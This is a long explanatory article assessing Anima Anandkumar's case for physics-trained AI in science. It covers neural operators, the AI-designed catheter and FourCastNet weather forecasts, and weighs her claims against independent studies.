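# Anima Anandkumar's case that AI should serve science first

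## Who Anima Anandkumar is and what she has argued

Anima Anandkumar is a professor of computing and mathematical sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). She builds AI systems that simulate physical processes such as weather, fluid flow and plasma behaviour in fusion reactors. She also argues, in talks, essays and interviews, that AI could greatly speed up science and that models trained on text cannot do this alone. She calls the field AI+Science, meaning AI methods that AI researchers and scientists develop together to model, predict and design things in the physical world.

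A language model is an AI system trained mainly on text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most AI agents, run on one. Anandkumar's models learn instead from measurements and simulations of the physical world. They take over work that scientists have usually done with partial differential equations (PDEs), which relate the change of a quantity over time to its variation across space. For heat in a thin metal bar the PDE is

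∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²

where u is the temperature at position x and time t, and α is a constant that depends on the metal. A spot on the bar warms up if it is colder than the average of the metal on either side of it, and the larger the gap, the faster it warms.

Nobody can solve such equations exactly for most real problems, so engineers use a numerical solver, a conventional program that lays a grid over the object and calculates approximate values at each point, one short time step after another. Finer detail requires a finer grid, and the amount of computation grows quickly because halving the spacing in three dimensions means eight times as many points. In *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, an essay for the journal *Dædalus*, Anandkumar (2026) points out that this is why global climate models still cannot resolve clouds. Her alternative is the neural operator,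 a kind of neural network that learns to produce a solver's answers far faster.

### Career

Anandkumar studied at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, took a PhD at Cornell and did postdoctoral research at MIT. According to her official Caltech biography, *Animashree (Anima) Anandkumar*, her early work was on the mathematics of machine learning, including tensor methods and non-convex optimisation (the type of problem that arises in training a neural network). She then became principal scientist at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, where she led AI research and worked on some of the first AI products on the cloud.

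Anandkumar came to Caltech in 2017. The chip maker Nvidia hired her the following year, and she was a director there for five years while also working as a professor. Dastin reported for Reuters, in *The AI founders who walked away from Bezos-backed Prometheus*, that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented her work on neural operators at the company's annual conference in 2021.

Anandkumar recalls that many of her new colleagues at Caltech doubted AI would have a lasting effect on their fields, because most sciences have nothing comparable to the enormous quantities of text and images on the internet. At least one colleague, the mathematician Sergei Gukov, says he was skeptical too. He told Savage, in *Seeing the Whole Board*, an article for Caltech's magazine, that he taught himself to build neural networks expecting to show they were irrelevant to his work, but changed his mind.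 The shortage of data has shaped Anandkumar's research ever since, and is a large part of why she wants to build known physical laws into AI models rather than rely on examples alone.

### AI4Science

In the summer of 2018, Anandkumar and Yisong Yue, another Caltech computer scientist, launched AI4Science, an initiative to bring AI researchers together with experts in other disciplines. Caltech's *AI4Science* lists among its activities talks, tutorials, courses and weekly office hours at which researchers from any field can ask computer scientists for help. Yue teaches PhD students a class on the basics of AI and the tools they might use, and he stresses that they need good data first. Savage reports that seven years after the launch, the two had worked with lead researchers from other fields on a dozen projects.

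Amazon Web Services, Anandkumar's former employer, sponsors the two main programmes that Caltech's *AI4science* describes, which are fellowships for graduate students and postdocs and grants of cloud computing time. Two of the 24 fellows Caltech names, Zongyi Li and Nikola Kovachki, are lead authors of central papers on neural operators. The computing grants have supported work on tsunami hazards, insect populations, nicotine addiction and many other subjects. A Caltech fund, the Carver Mead New Adventures programme, pays for seed grants. The support goes to people and projects already at Caltech, and the university lists no professors hired through the initiative.

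Since 2023 the Margot and Tom Pritzker Foundation has also supported a partnership with the University of Chicago. Anandkumar and Rebecca Willett of Chicago created a joint conference on AI and science that year, and the foundation later agreed to fund it for three more years, according to Caltech's *Pritzker AI+Science 2025 Conference*.

AI4Science is broader than Anandkumar's argument. Many of its projects use AI to sort through observations, not to replace a simulation, and her collaborations at Caltech include work with language models. She works with Frances Arnold, who won the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, on generative models that propose gene sequences for new enzymes. The initiative is good evidence that scientists in many fields find AI useful, but little evidence about whether they need models trained on physics in particular.

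### How her contrast with chatbots sharpened

Anandkumar did not start out as a critic of language models. When she appeared on a podcast in January 2023, the host gave the episode a title that credited them with transforming her field: Charrington (2023), in *How LLMs and Generative AI are Revolutionizing AI for Science*, talked with her about protein folding, generative models and neural operators together. (An LLM is a large language model.)

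On 19 May 2023 she briefed the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside experts who advise the US president, alongside Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. According to the minutes, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023), she began with a language model that her team had trained on the known genomes of viruses and bacteria, and then on coronavirus variants from the first year of the pandemic. It predicted later variants, including delta and omicron. She then turned to neural operators and to weather forecasts about 45,000 times faster than those of existing models. She closed by calling for a "foundation model for science", a single model with broad abilities that scientists could adapt to many purposes. Caltech's *Anima Anandkumar Briefs PCAST on AI Enabling Science*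 quotes her on this at some length. Neither account shows her contrasting the idea with chatbots. In February 2024 she showed similar slides to the National AI Advisory Committee, another federal panel, covering genomes, weather, fusion and chip-making as well as a foundation model for science and engineering (Anandkumar, 2024).

Anandkumar (2024) was blunter two months later in *AI that connects the digital and physical worlds*, her talk at the TED conference that April. She imagined asking ChatGPT for a better aircraft wing. It might suggest a design, or even draw it, but nobody would know whether it was any good. Language models "hallucinate because they have no physical grounding", she said in VoiceTube's transcript. They may help generate ideas, but "they cannot attack the hard part of science", by which she meant simulating physics well enough to replace laboratory experiments.

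In 2025 she repeated the positive half of this case. In February she accepted an award from TIME in Dubai and spoke of systems "with universal physical understanding". In May she joined James Manyika, Joëlle Barral and Pushmeet Kohli for a session on AI for science at Google I/O, the company's developer conference. Google's description of the session promoted both a medical dialogue agent and the protein model AlphaFold. In November she opened the second conference with Chicago and, Caltech reported, called the need for physical experiments a core bottleneck in research.

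Her 2026 *Dædalus* essay is the fullest statement of her view, and in some ways it is more generous to language models than the TED talk. Anandkumar grants that they have reached gold-medal level in mathematics contests, changed how people write software, and had some success in predicting chemical syntheses and finding new uses for drugs. They may be part of scientific discovery, she writes, but "they are not the complete answer". She also extends her criticism from text to model design, arguing that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, cope badly with processes that run across very different scales.

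In March of the same year, she joined the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, and in September TIME named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI, according to *Caltech’s Anima Anandkumar figures in TIME 100 AI list* (Kumar, 2026). She also began to state her views more forcefully. In August she said on the Latent Space podcast, in *We have foundation models for language, not for physics*, that "all of the world's compute will not be enough" to run a transformer for simulations at industrial scale. In October she said in Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026) that physical grounding and the ability to simulate an experiment before running it are "missing in current just language-based AI".

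The harshest version of her argument is a Hindustan Times headline, *Junk LLM obsession and use AI to better understand the world* (2026), published on 12 November 2026 after she spoke at a summit in India. Those are the headline writer's words, not a quotation from her. The newspaper's summary says she offered a corrective to the industry's obsession with chatbots and autonomous agents, which is closer to what she has said elsewhere. The makers of *#WAY_Anima*, a documentary about her, also use their own words. They write that most governments understand chatbots but not AI for the physical world, which they compare to roads and water.

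Some of the hardening may be due to the occasion, since a government briefing and a conference talk call for different tones. She has also continued to work with language models. She led the team behind LeanDojo, open-source software that combines them with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. She objects to expecting such models to supply knowledge of the physical world that text does not contain.

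### Accelerated Understanding

Anandkumar also has a commercial interest in being right. She and Benedikt Jenik, an engineer who specialises in AI infrastructure, started a company called Accelerated Understanding in early 2024 and launched it publicly on 25 August 2026. It plans to sell businesses one physics model for many purposes, including chip design, robotics, extreme weather and geological data for energy companies. She told Business Standard that the company was already working with chip makers but declined to name them.

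The company says its model handled 5 trillion pieces of data in a single prompt in tests. Dastin puts this at about 5 million times what the flagship models of Anthropic and Google can typically take in. The comparison needs care because a piece of physics data is not much like a word. A simulation that records one number at each point of a grid, with 1,500 points along each of the three spatial dimensions and 1,500 time steps, already produces about 5 trillion numbers. The test shows that the model can accept a problem of industrial size, but not how accurate its predictions are.

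She turned down a large offer to build it. In late 2024, according to meeting records that Reuters saw, the investor Vik Bajaj discussed a collaboration with the two founders over dinner near Los Angeles. He and the founders later discussed an offer letter for "Project Prometheus", a venture backed by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Under its terms, Anandkumar could have been the company's public face, a board member and the owner of its scientific vision. She and Jenik could have had a joint 35% stake and a combined salary of $1 million a year, rising to $2 million after three months. The letter also outlined more than $2 billion in capital. The two kept building on their own. Prometheus, which declined to comment to Reuters, raised $12 billion in June 2026 for AI that can automate the manufacture of complex physical systems.

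Anandkumar was asking for a foundation model for science in May 2023, before she founded her company, so the idea did not come from the business. But she began to draw a sharper contrast with chatbots at about the time she founded it, and by the autumn of 2026 she was selling what she said language-based AI lacked. Her commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from people outside her company and research group, though it doesn't count against the argument itself.

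### Three claims

Anandkumar makes three claims that need different evidence. The first is that science is the most important use of AI. The second is that the cost and time of testing ideas, not a shortage of ideas, hold science back. The third is that AI models trained on physics will reduce that cost and time, which models trained on text cannot do.

The claim that Anandkumar has stated least clearly is that AI should serve science first. In *Dædalus* she writes of AI's "most transformative impact in enabling scientific discoveries", but she is comparing ways of using AI within science, and says that the greatest gain lies in making experiments less necessary. She does not compare science with teaching, office work or other uses of AI. Her remark to TIME, as Kumar reports it, comes closer. She pointed to concerns that data centres will serve only for surveillance, called that one possible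 future and said that "if democracy is alive" people will want them to work on weather, climate and scientific discovery as well. She treats science here as a better use than surveillance, but does not rank it against anything else. At the November summit she predicted, in the paraphrase of Hindustan Times' *Frontier language models, 'autonomous AI scientist', and more* (2026), that consequential breakthroughs would come from scientific discoveries in the next few years, and she encouraged investment in technical research and the humanities. She could predict this and still think other uses matter just as much. Her own words support the claim that science should get a good share of the computing power and money going into AI, but not that it should come before everything else.

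She is far more definite that the bottleneck in scientific discovery is identifying which hypotheses will work. In *Dædalus*, she calls discovery "a needle in the haystack problem" and argues that an AI system that proposes more hypotheses only enlarges the search unless it can also predict which ones will succeed.

Anandkumar said at TED that text alone is not sufficient for modelling physical phenomena. In the essay, she similarly writes that confidence that an idea will work physically is "unlikely to come solely from textual data". Both statements are compatible with using language models together with simulators.

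## Her argument: simulate experiments instead of generating more ideas

Anandkumar starts from the haystack problem, which is that ideas are plentiful but testing one means collecting data and running laboratory experiments. In *Dædalus*, she gives no figures for how much this slows science. The problem is worse in some sciences than in others. A new drug can take years to test, while a proof-checking program can check a finished mathematical proof in minutes.

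Her next premise is that text alone cannot show which ideas will work. She used an aircraft wing as an example in her TED talk and weather forecasting in Shaastra's *Teaching physics to AI* (2024), where she said that a chatbot asked for tomorrow's weather may look it up in an app but "can't internally simulate what's happening".

Language models have since become much better at physics. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of a set of unpublished theoretical physics problems that take leading researchers about a day each. It is now hard to maintain that models trained mainly on text have no grasp of physics, but the narrower claim that they don't replace simulation still holds. Predicting the flow of air over a particular wing requires calculating a vast number of small interactions.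 A language model can write and run a numerical solver to do this, but the solver makes the prediction and takes as long as it always did.

Discovery also requires extrapolation, or giving correct answers for cases unlike any in the training data. Anandkumar writes that models trained only on examples do this badly and with too much confidence, so some early successes may have been luck, or cases that happened to be close to the training data. Known physical laws can help because the same equations govern both familiar and unfamiliar wing designs. But solving the equations directly often takes too long. By her account, an exact solution of Schrödinger's equation, which describes how matter behaves, would take longer than the age of the universe for a molecule with about a hundred electrons. She therefore wants AI models that learn from both data and physical laws, and run fast enough to replace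 many experiments.

### How many experiments a simulator could save

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate designs, of which 10 work, and nobody knows which. Testing them all takes 100 experiments per success. If an AI system adds another 1,000 candidates of the same quality, the laboratory can find 20 successes instead of 10, but each still takes 100 experiments. Anandkumar is right that adding more candidates like these does not help. But if 50 of the new candidates worked, each success among them would require only 20 experiments, so better ideas can relieve the bottleneck too.

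Now suppose the laboratory first runs the original 1,000 designs through a simulator that keeps 9 of the 10 good ones. The saving depends on how many of the 990 bad designs the simulator wrongly passes.

| Screening | Experiments | Working designs found | Experiments per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| Simulator wrongly passes 5% | about 59 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Simulator wrongly passes half | about 504 | 9 | 56 |

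A fast simulator is therefore of limited use unless it is also accurate, particularly on new designs, which is why extrapolation matters so much to Anandkumar. But by the same arithmetic, a language model that ranked the designs equally well would save just as many experiments as a neural operator, and so would a numerical solver if the laboratory could wait for its results.

### How a neural operator works

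Anandkumar told Shaastra that neural operators were "more of an accident". She and her colleagues were asking applied mathematicians, including Andrew Stuart and Kaushik Bhattacharya, for a general way to describe physical phenomena, and the answer was partial differential equations (PDEs). Other researchers had tried to solve PDEs with neural networks, but with little success unless their methods still included a numerical solver. Her group concluded that the problem was that the networks worked at only one resolution.

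The method builds on a classical one for linear equations. Take a metal bar of length 1 with ice at both ends, so that the ends stay at temperature zero. Heat the bar along its length at a rate f(x) and wait until the temperature u(x) stops changing. In suitable units,

−u″ = f

where u″ is the second derivative of the temperature along the bar. The solution is an integral over the whole bar:

u(x) = ∫ G(x,y) f(y) dy

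Mathematicians call G the Green's function. It gives the temperature at x that results from one unit of heat at y, and the integral adds up the effects of all the heated points. For this bar, G(x,y) is y(1−x) when y is less than x, and x(1−y) otherwise. If the heating is even, so that f = 1 everywhere, the two parts of the integral give

u(x) = (1−x)·x²/2 + x·(1−x)²/2 = x(1−x)/2

The temperature is zero at both ends and 1/8 in the middle, and its second derivative is −1, as the equation requires. With G, one more integral gives the temperature for any other heating pattern.

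A computer replaces the integral with a sum over grid points, multiplying each point's contribution by the length of bar it represents. If the points lie at the centres of equal sections, 3 points give a temperature of 0.139 in the middle of the bar, 5 points give 0.130 and 15 points give 0.126. The exact value is 0.125. The same G works on every grid, and the error shrinks as the grid gets finer.

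For most real systems nobody can write down anything like G, so a neural operator learns a substitute. Berner, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Approaches for Extending Neural Architectures to Function Spaces for Operator Learning*, a paper that Anandkumar co-wrote, start from an ordinary neural network. A standard layer has a separate learned number for every pair of input and output points, so a layer built for 100 points cannot accept 200. They replace this table of numbers with a learned function κ(x,y), the kernel, which supplies a number for any two positions. A typical layer then computes

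v(x) = σ( w·f(x) + ∫ κ(x,y) f(y) dy + b(x) )

Here κ takes the place of G, and κ, w and b are all learned. The function σ is a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Without σ, the model could represent only linear equations, in which doubling the heat doubles the rise in temperature. Air and plasma follow nonlinear equations, which the model can represent by stacking several layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. To train the model, researchers run a numerical solver on many inputs and adjust the kernels until the model's outputs match the solver's. Mathematicians have proved that a neural operator can approximate any continuous map from one function to another to any desired accuracy, but the proof does not guarantee that training on a limited set of examples will find that approximation.

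Calculating the integral directly is slow because every output point depends on every input point. The Fourier neural operator avoids this by assuming that the kernel depends only on x − y, the position of one point relative to the other. This makes the integral a convolution, which becomes multiplication once the computer splits the function into waves of different frequencies. Each layer makes this split, multiplies the low-frequency waves by learned numbers, discards the rest and adds the results back together. With a million grid points, this takes tens of millions of steps instead of a trillion. Because the learned numbers apply to waves rather than grid points, they also work on other grids.

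Anandkumar likes to compare this to computer graphics. A raster image has a fixed number of pixels and blurs when enlarged, while a vector image consists of mathematical shapes and stays sharp. She says ordinary neural networks are like raster images and neural operators are like vector images. The comparison is right in that a neural operator can produce a value at any point. But a vector image already contains all its detail, whereas a neural operator trained only on coarse simulations has no information about small eddies, so its sharp output may be wrong. Anandkumar uses known physical laws to fill in the missing detail.

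### Training on physical laws

The usual way to do this is to penalise the model during training for breaking the equation. For the evenly heated bar, u″ + 1 should be zero everywhere. If the model predicts u = x(1−x), twice the right answer, then u″ = −2 and the error is −1 at every point. Training can reduce that error without being given the correct temperatures. Researchers can also apply the penalty on a finer grid than their data came from, so the model could be more accurate than its training data. Another option is to build a law or symmetry into the model's design, as Anandkumar's weather model does with the shape of the globe.

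Physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) use the same penalty to find one solution of one equation. A PINN can be trained without solved examples, but it needs retraining for each new pattern of heating. Berner and colleagues explain that a neural operator learns the whole map from heating patterns to temperatures, so it can handle a new pattern in one quick run. Anandkumar objects that PINNs are often intractable to train for problems that change over time, and that even a successful one is typically no faster than a numerical solver. She grants that they have helped mathematicians make progress on a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow, where a single very precise solution can be valuable.

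Neural operators take a lot of computation to train, because somebody must first run the slow solver many times to produce the data. They save computation overall only if there are enough new cases to run afterwards. Anandkumar hopes to reduce the upfront work by training one model on many kinds of physics, starting with simple phenomena so that it needs less data on complex ones. By August 2024 her group had a model about the size of GPT-2, an early language model, that handled fluid flow, heat and waves. She said it did better than models trained on one kind of problem.

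A more serious alternative keeps the numerical solver. Engineers run it on a coarse grid, and a neural network corrects for whatever is too small for the grid to capture. *Coarse Graining with Neural Operators for Simulating Chaotic Systems* (Wang, Bonev and colleagues, 2024), which Anandkumar also co-wrote, argues that this does not save work in the end, even though the solver already contains much of the physics. Two flows can have the same average speed in every grid cell but contain different small eddies, and therefore develop differently. The network receives the same input for both and learns the average of the two correct answers, which may be wrong for each of them. A bigger network has the same problem. Giving it past states or adding randomness helps only if researchers have a great deal of fine-grid data, and in that case they could calculate the long-run statistics they want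 directly from that data.

Wang and colleagues instead train a neural operator on coarse simulations, which take little compute, and then on a little fine-grid data and the equation itself. In a test on turbulence, it ran 330 times faster than the full simulation, with an error of about 10% in how energy divides between large and small eddies. The solver with a learned correction was 60 times slower than the neural operator and had an error of about 186%. But both methods were trained on only about 100 time steps from a single fine-grid run. Earlier work on learned corrections used thousands of steps from hundreds of runs and had much lower errors. The test is a good reason to prefer neural operators when fine-grid data are scarce, but it is weak evidence about how the methods compare when such data are plentiful. The proof also covers only corrections that engineers add to a coarse solver's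 output, and only the long-run statistics of chaotic systems.

### The catheter

Anandkumar's most frequent example is a urinary catheter, a thin tube that drains the bladder. About an eighth of US patients who use one get an infection, as do about a quarter in developing countries, according to Scientific American's *AI-Optimized Catheter Design Could Prevent Urinary Tract Infections without Drugs*. One cause is that bacteria can swim up the tube. Urine flows quickly in the middle and slowly along the wall, and near the wall the flow turns bacteria to face upstream.

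Tingtao Zhou, a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech, mentioned this to the engineer Chiara Daraio as a curiosity, and she suggested trying simple shapes inside the tube. The team settled on triangular ridges like shark fins. In simulations, the slopes of the ridges sent bacteria away from the wall, and the faster flow around the tips turned them back downstream. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Anandkumar said of her collaborators, "The idea was entirely theirs." They came to her students to find out what shape the ridges should be.

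*AI-aided geometric design of anti-infection catheters* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers chose the catheter's shape. They simulated 1,000 random designs with ridges of different height, width, spacing and tilt, and trained a Fourier neural operator to predict where the bacteria would end up. Its error on 100 other designs was about 4%. It assessed a design in 0.005 seconds, 120,000 times faster than the conventional simulation, which took 10 minutes. The researchers could also use it to calculate how a small change in each dimension would affect the bacteria, and so improve the shape step by step. After about 1,500 steps they had ridges 30 micrometres high and 62 micrometres apart, for a channel 100 micrometres wide. A conventional simulation confirmed the prediction.

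In simulations, this design did about 20% better than the shapes in the training data. Its ridges were as tall as the team's limits allowed and almost as close together as they allowed, so an engineer might have guessed much of the design. It was also in or near the range that the training designs covered, so the model did not have to extrapolate far.

The time saved was smaller than it first appears. *AI-aided Geometric Design of Anti-infection Catheters* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023), a preprint, compares the 15 seconds the final search took with three days for a search using the numerical solver. But according to the journal version, producing the training data took 10 hours on 50 graphics processors, and the whole process took less than a day. The journal version also acknowledges that the team could have used other methods, including a search with a numerical solver.

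The laboratory work began with flat channels under a microscope. Bacteria gathered at a sharp corner, so the team rounded the corners. They then 3D-printed tubes, connected them to a reservoir of *E. coli* for an hour, cut them into pieces and counted the bacteria that grew from each piece. With no flow, the ridged tubes had about a tenth as many bacteria as smooth ones. At a flow of 8.9 millilitres an hour, they had less than a hundredth as many.

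Anandkumar writes in *Dædalus* that the design "required only one set of physical experiments for validation", and she told Business Standard that the team printed it only at the end. According to Caltech's *Aided by AI, New Catheter Design Prevents Bacterial Infections*, however, the team had already printed tubes with triangular ridges and measured the hundredfold reduction before using the neural operator, and the optimised shape then added 5% in simulations. The journal article does not resolve this discrepancy because it compares the optimised tubes only with smooth ones. If Caltech's account is right, most of the benefit came from a person's idea of putting ridges in the tube. That fits poorly with the premise that science does not lack ideas, although simulation did help the team see that this idea was good.

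There appears to be no published trial of the catheter in patients, although the design received a US patent, *Anti-infection fluidic channel* (2024). Glenn Werneburg, a urologist at the Cleveland Clinic who was not involved, called the results exciting but told Scientific American that other species of bacteria behave differently from *E. coli*. Anandkumar agreed that designing for them might take more research and data. Patients may also keep a catheter in for up to three months rather than an hour. *Different factors control long-term versus short-term outcomes for bacterial colonisation* (Bull, Tavaddod and colleagues, 2025) models how bacteria also spread up the outside of the tube and multiply in the bladder, where ridges on the tube's inner wall would not stop them. A medical review, *Venous access devices*, describes what seems to be the same result as a hundredfold reduction in infection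 rates, but the team counted bacteria in printed tubes and did not measure infections.

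## How well the weather, materials and biology results support her

Weather forecasting is the best test of Anandkumar's case because forecasters can compare every prediction with what happened, and AI has to beat physics-based models that are already very good. Her evidence is FourCastNet, which she developed with colleagues at Nvidia, Caltech, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and several other universities.

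### FourCastNet

FourCastNet learned from ERA5, a public reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts makes by combining observations with a physics-based model. In *FourCastNet*, Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) trained the model on 54,020 snapshots of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2015, six hours apart. Each snapshot contains 20 quantities, such as wind, temperature and humidity, on a grid with points about 30 km apart at the equator. The model learned to predict the next snapshot from the current one. For longer forecasts, it uses each prediction as the next input, so a week takes 28 steps. Training took about 16 hours on 64 graphics processors.

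In tests on 2018 weather, FourCastNet's forecasts were about as accurate as the European Centre's for the first three days and slightly less accurate for the rest of the week. In the first two days they were sometimes better, including for rain and wind. But FourCastNet underestimated extreme rainfall by more than twice as much as the European model did.

The figure of 45,000 times faster, which Anandkumar gave to the president's advisers in 2023, is an estimate for a version of FourCastNet that nobody trained. Pathak and colleagues calculated that the real model was about 145,000 times faster than the European model, computer for computer, but the European model used a finer grid, with points 18 km apart. They estimated that the speed-up would be 45,000 times if FourCastNet used that grid too. They also noted that the European model calculates many more quantities, obeys the laws of physics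 and is generally more accurate. *FourCastNet* (Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues, 2022), the later paper that Anandkumar cites in *Dædalus*, puts the speed-up at 80,000 times and describes the accuracy as "approaching" the state of the art.

The third version, described in *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), is much better. It produces an ensemble, a set of forecasts that together show how likely each outcome is. On weather from 2020, it was more accurate than the European Centre's ensemble and nearly matched Google DeepMind's GenCast. It made a 15-day forecast in one minute, compared with eight minutes for GenCast and about an hour for the European model. It was therefore 60 times faster than the European model, or nearly 6,000 times faster if one counts the 96 conventional processors the European model ran on against FourCastNet 3's single graphics processor.

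Anandkumar writes in *Dædalus* that her weather model is tens of thousands of times faster than physics-based forecasts and also more accurate. Neither the paper on the 2022 version, which had that speed, nor the paper on the 2025 version, which has that accuracy, reports both for the same model. She also writes that FourCastNet 3 surpasses other AI models in medium-range skill, a stronger claim than the one in the model's own paper.

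Researchers outside her group found similar results. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of the paths of 106 tropical cyclones between 2021 and 2023. FourCastNet 3 did better than the European ensemble on 58% of the storms, and GenCast on 68%. GenCast beat FourCastNet 3 on 62%, although FourCastNet 3 was closer on peak winds for about the first six days. FGN, a newer Google DeepMind model, beat the European ensemble on about 90% of 41 storms in 2025.

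### Rivals and weather agencies

Anandkumar calls FourCastNet the first high-resolution weather model based entirely on AI, and she appears to be right. When it came out in February 2022, the leading AI model used a grid eight times coarser, too coarse to show a hurricane properly.

She also writes that FourCastNet led Huawei and Google DeepMind to pursue AI weather models. Huawei's Pangu-Weather and DeepMind's GraphCast appeared nine and ten months later, so FourCastNet may well have encouraged both companies. But DeepMind had already published work on AI rainfall forecasts in 2021, and neither company adopted FourCastNet's design.

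She claims only that the European Centre and others host AI models alongside their traditional forecasts so that people can compare them. An archive belonging to NOAA, the US weather agency, also includes FourCastNet forecasts. But agencies mostly use other models for their own forecasts. The European Centre put its own AI model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025, and NOAA followed that December with a model based on GraphCast. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have rapidly adopted WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google model that has run live since June 2025.

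### Whether the design matters

If neural operators were the reason for FourCastNet's success, models with other designs should do worse. They don't.

| Model | Design | Result against the European Centre's physics-based forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet (2022) | Transformer modified with a Fourier step | Similar for three days, then slightly behind |
| Pangu-Weather | Transformer | Better on wind in 2020, but not on temperature |
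| GraphCast | Graph neural network, which passes information between linked points | Better on wind and temperature in 2020 |
| GenCast | Diffusion model, which refines random noise into a forecast | Better on 68% of cyclone tracks, 2021–2023 |
| FourCastNet 3 | Neural operator on a sphere | Better on 58% of the same tracks |
| FGN | Four networks with random variations | Better on about 90% of cyclone tracks in 2025 |

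The results for Pangu-Weather and GraphCast come from *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). AIFS also combines a transformer with a graph network, which is further evidence that the European Centre did not need a neural operator. Bonev and colleagues themselves write that leading AI models have competitive medium-range skill, "with little to disambiguate between them". Even the first FourCastNet was partly a transformer, and its developers did not make it obey any physical law. They took a transformer designed for images and used a Fourier step instead of comparing every patch with every other, which would have been too slow.

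These models were all trained on ERA5. Anandkumar says that this already makes AI weather models "physics-informed", because a physics-based model helped to produce the data. She is probably right, but the same is true of her rivals' models. The weather results strongly support training on physical data instead of text, but they are only weak evidence that neural operators work better than transformers.

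FourCastNet's later versions can simulate months or years of weather, and she makes the bolder claim that other AI weather models cannot. She argues that most of them treat the globe as a flat rectangle, so errors build up near the poles until the simulation breaks down. The later FourCastNet versions instead account for its spherical shape. Some evidence supports her. FourCastNet 3's forecasts remain realistic for 60 days, while Bonev and colleagues found a build-up of small-scale noise in GenCast and in an ensemble version of AIFS. Such noise can precede a breakdown in conventional models. ACE2, a climate model from the research institute Ai2 that uses the same spherical design, can simulate about a century.

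But other designs can be stable too. Nathaniel Cresswell-Clay and colleagues at the University of Washington simulated 1,000 years of the present climate with a convolutional network, a type long used for images, on a mesh that divides the globe into equal areas. Their result supports her view that a model should respect the shape of the Earth, but it also shows that a stable simulation doesn't require a neural operator.

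### Weather unlike the training data

Extrapolation is central to Anandkumar's argument, and the most direct test of it used FourCastNet itself. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, asked whether the model could forecast storms stronger than any it had learned from. (A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.) They trained FourCastNet 25 times, using five versions of the data and five random starting points for each:

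- all the data
- no snapshots with very low pressure in the tropics, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms
- the same number of snapshots removed at random, with the strong storms kept
- no strong storms in the western Pacific
- no strong storms in the North Atlantic

They then ran 5,100 forecasts of 20 Category 5 storms with each of the main versions. The models trained on strong storms predicted the fall in pressure fairly well but underestimated it. Those trained without strong storms hardly ever predicted a pressure below 980 hectopascals, while the pressure in the real storms fell below 970. If a forecast started when the storm was already stronger than any in the training data, these models predicted that it would weaken. A few of their runs reached 970, but only because they had become unstable and were about to break down. These models predicted ordinary weather as well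 as the others did, so a forecaster would have had no warning that they would fail on strong storms.

The models whose training data lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better in that ocean, presumably because they had learned from similar storms in the other ocean. This fits Anandkumar's suggestion that a hurricane has a distinctive physical signature that a model can learn from a few examples, though those examples have to include strong storms.

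In her *Dædalus* essay, Anandkumar cites this study as evidence that "some AI weather models" cannot forecast gray swans. She does not mention that the model was FourCastNet, or that two of the study's researchers helped create it. Earlier in the essay, she credits FourCastNet with predicting Hurricanes Lee and Beryl days before traditional models, but the article she cites dates from September 2023, and Beryl formed in 2024. She adds that a few such successes prove little.

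Her remedy is to build in more physics. Sun and colleagues checked whether FourCastNet's forecasts obeyed one relevant law, under which the pressure pulling air towards a storm's centre should balance the forces from the storm's rotation and the Earth's. Within about 200 km of the centre, the forecasts broke this law even when the model was trained on all the data. That version still predicted strong storms fairly well, so the missing law cannot be the whole reason for the failure. The researchers did not test whether enforcing it would help.

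The evidence on other extremes has shifted during 2026. Zhang and colleagues tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a third AI model, Fuxi, on about 250,000 heat, cold and wind records set in 2020, each a value outside the 1979–2017 range for that place and month. The European Centre's physics-based model had smaller errors in almost every comparison, and the AI models fell further short when records were broken by wider margins.

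Zhang then co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that the ranking depends heavily on the scoring. Scores based only on records that happened don't penalise a model for false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had checked for this separately, and their results still favoured the physics-based model. But the 2026 paper found that AI models generally scored better when false alarms were counted as well. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) reports that GraphCast beat the physics-based model on every type of record after a statistical correction to both. That correction uses the actual outcomes, so the comparison measures how much useful information the forecasts contain, not how good they would have been on the day.

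Comparing single forecasts is also a problem because many AI models learn to predict the average of all likely outcomes, which is rarely extreme. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues therefore compared ensembles on the heat records of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the European ensemble, but only 9% to 21% were hotter than every forecast from GenCast or FGN. A standard statistical correction lowered the European figure to between 9% and 16%, though the AI models still scored better overall.

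None of these studies of record-breaking weather tested FourCastNet, and they do not overturn the cyclone result. A temperature that breaks the April record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model's training data can include many similar days. GraphCast also predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, perhaps because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere, a possibility that *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* explores. Events with no counterpart anywhere in the training data are harder to predict.

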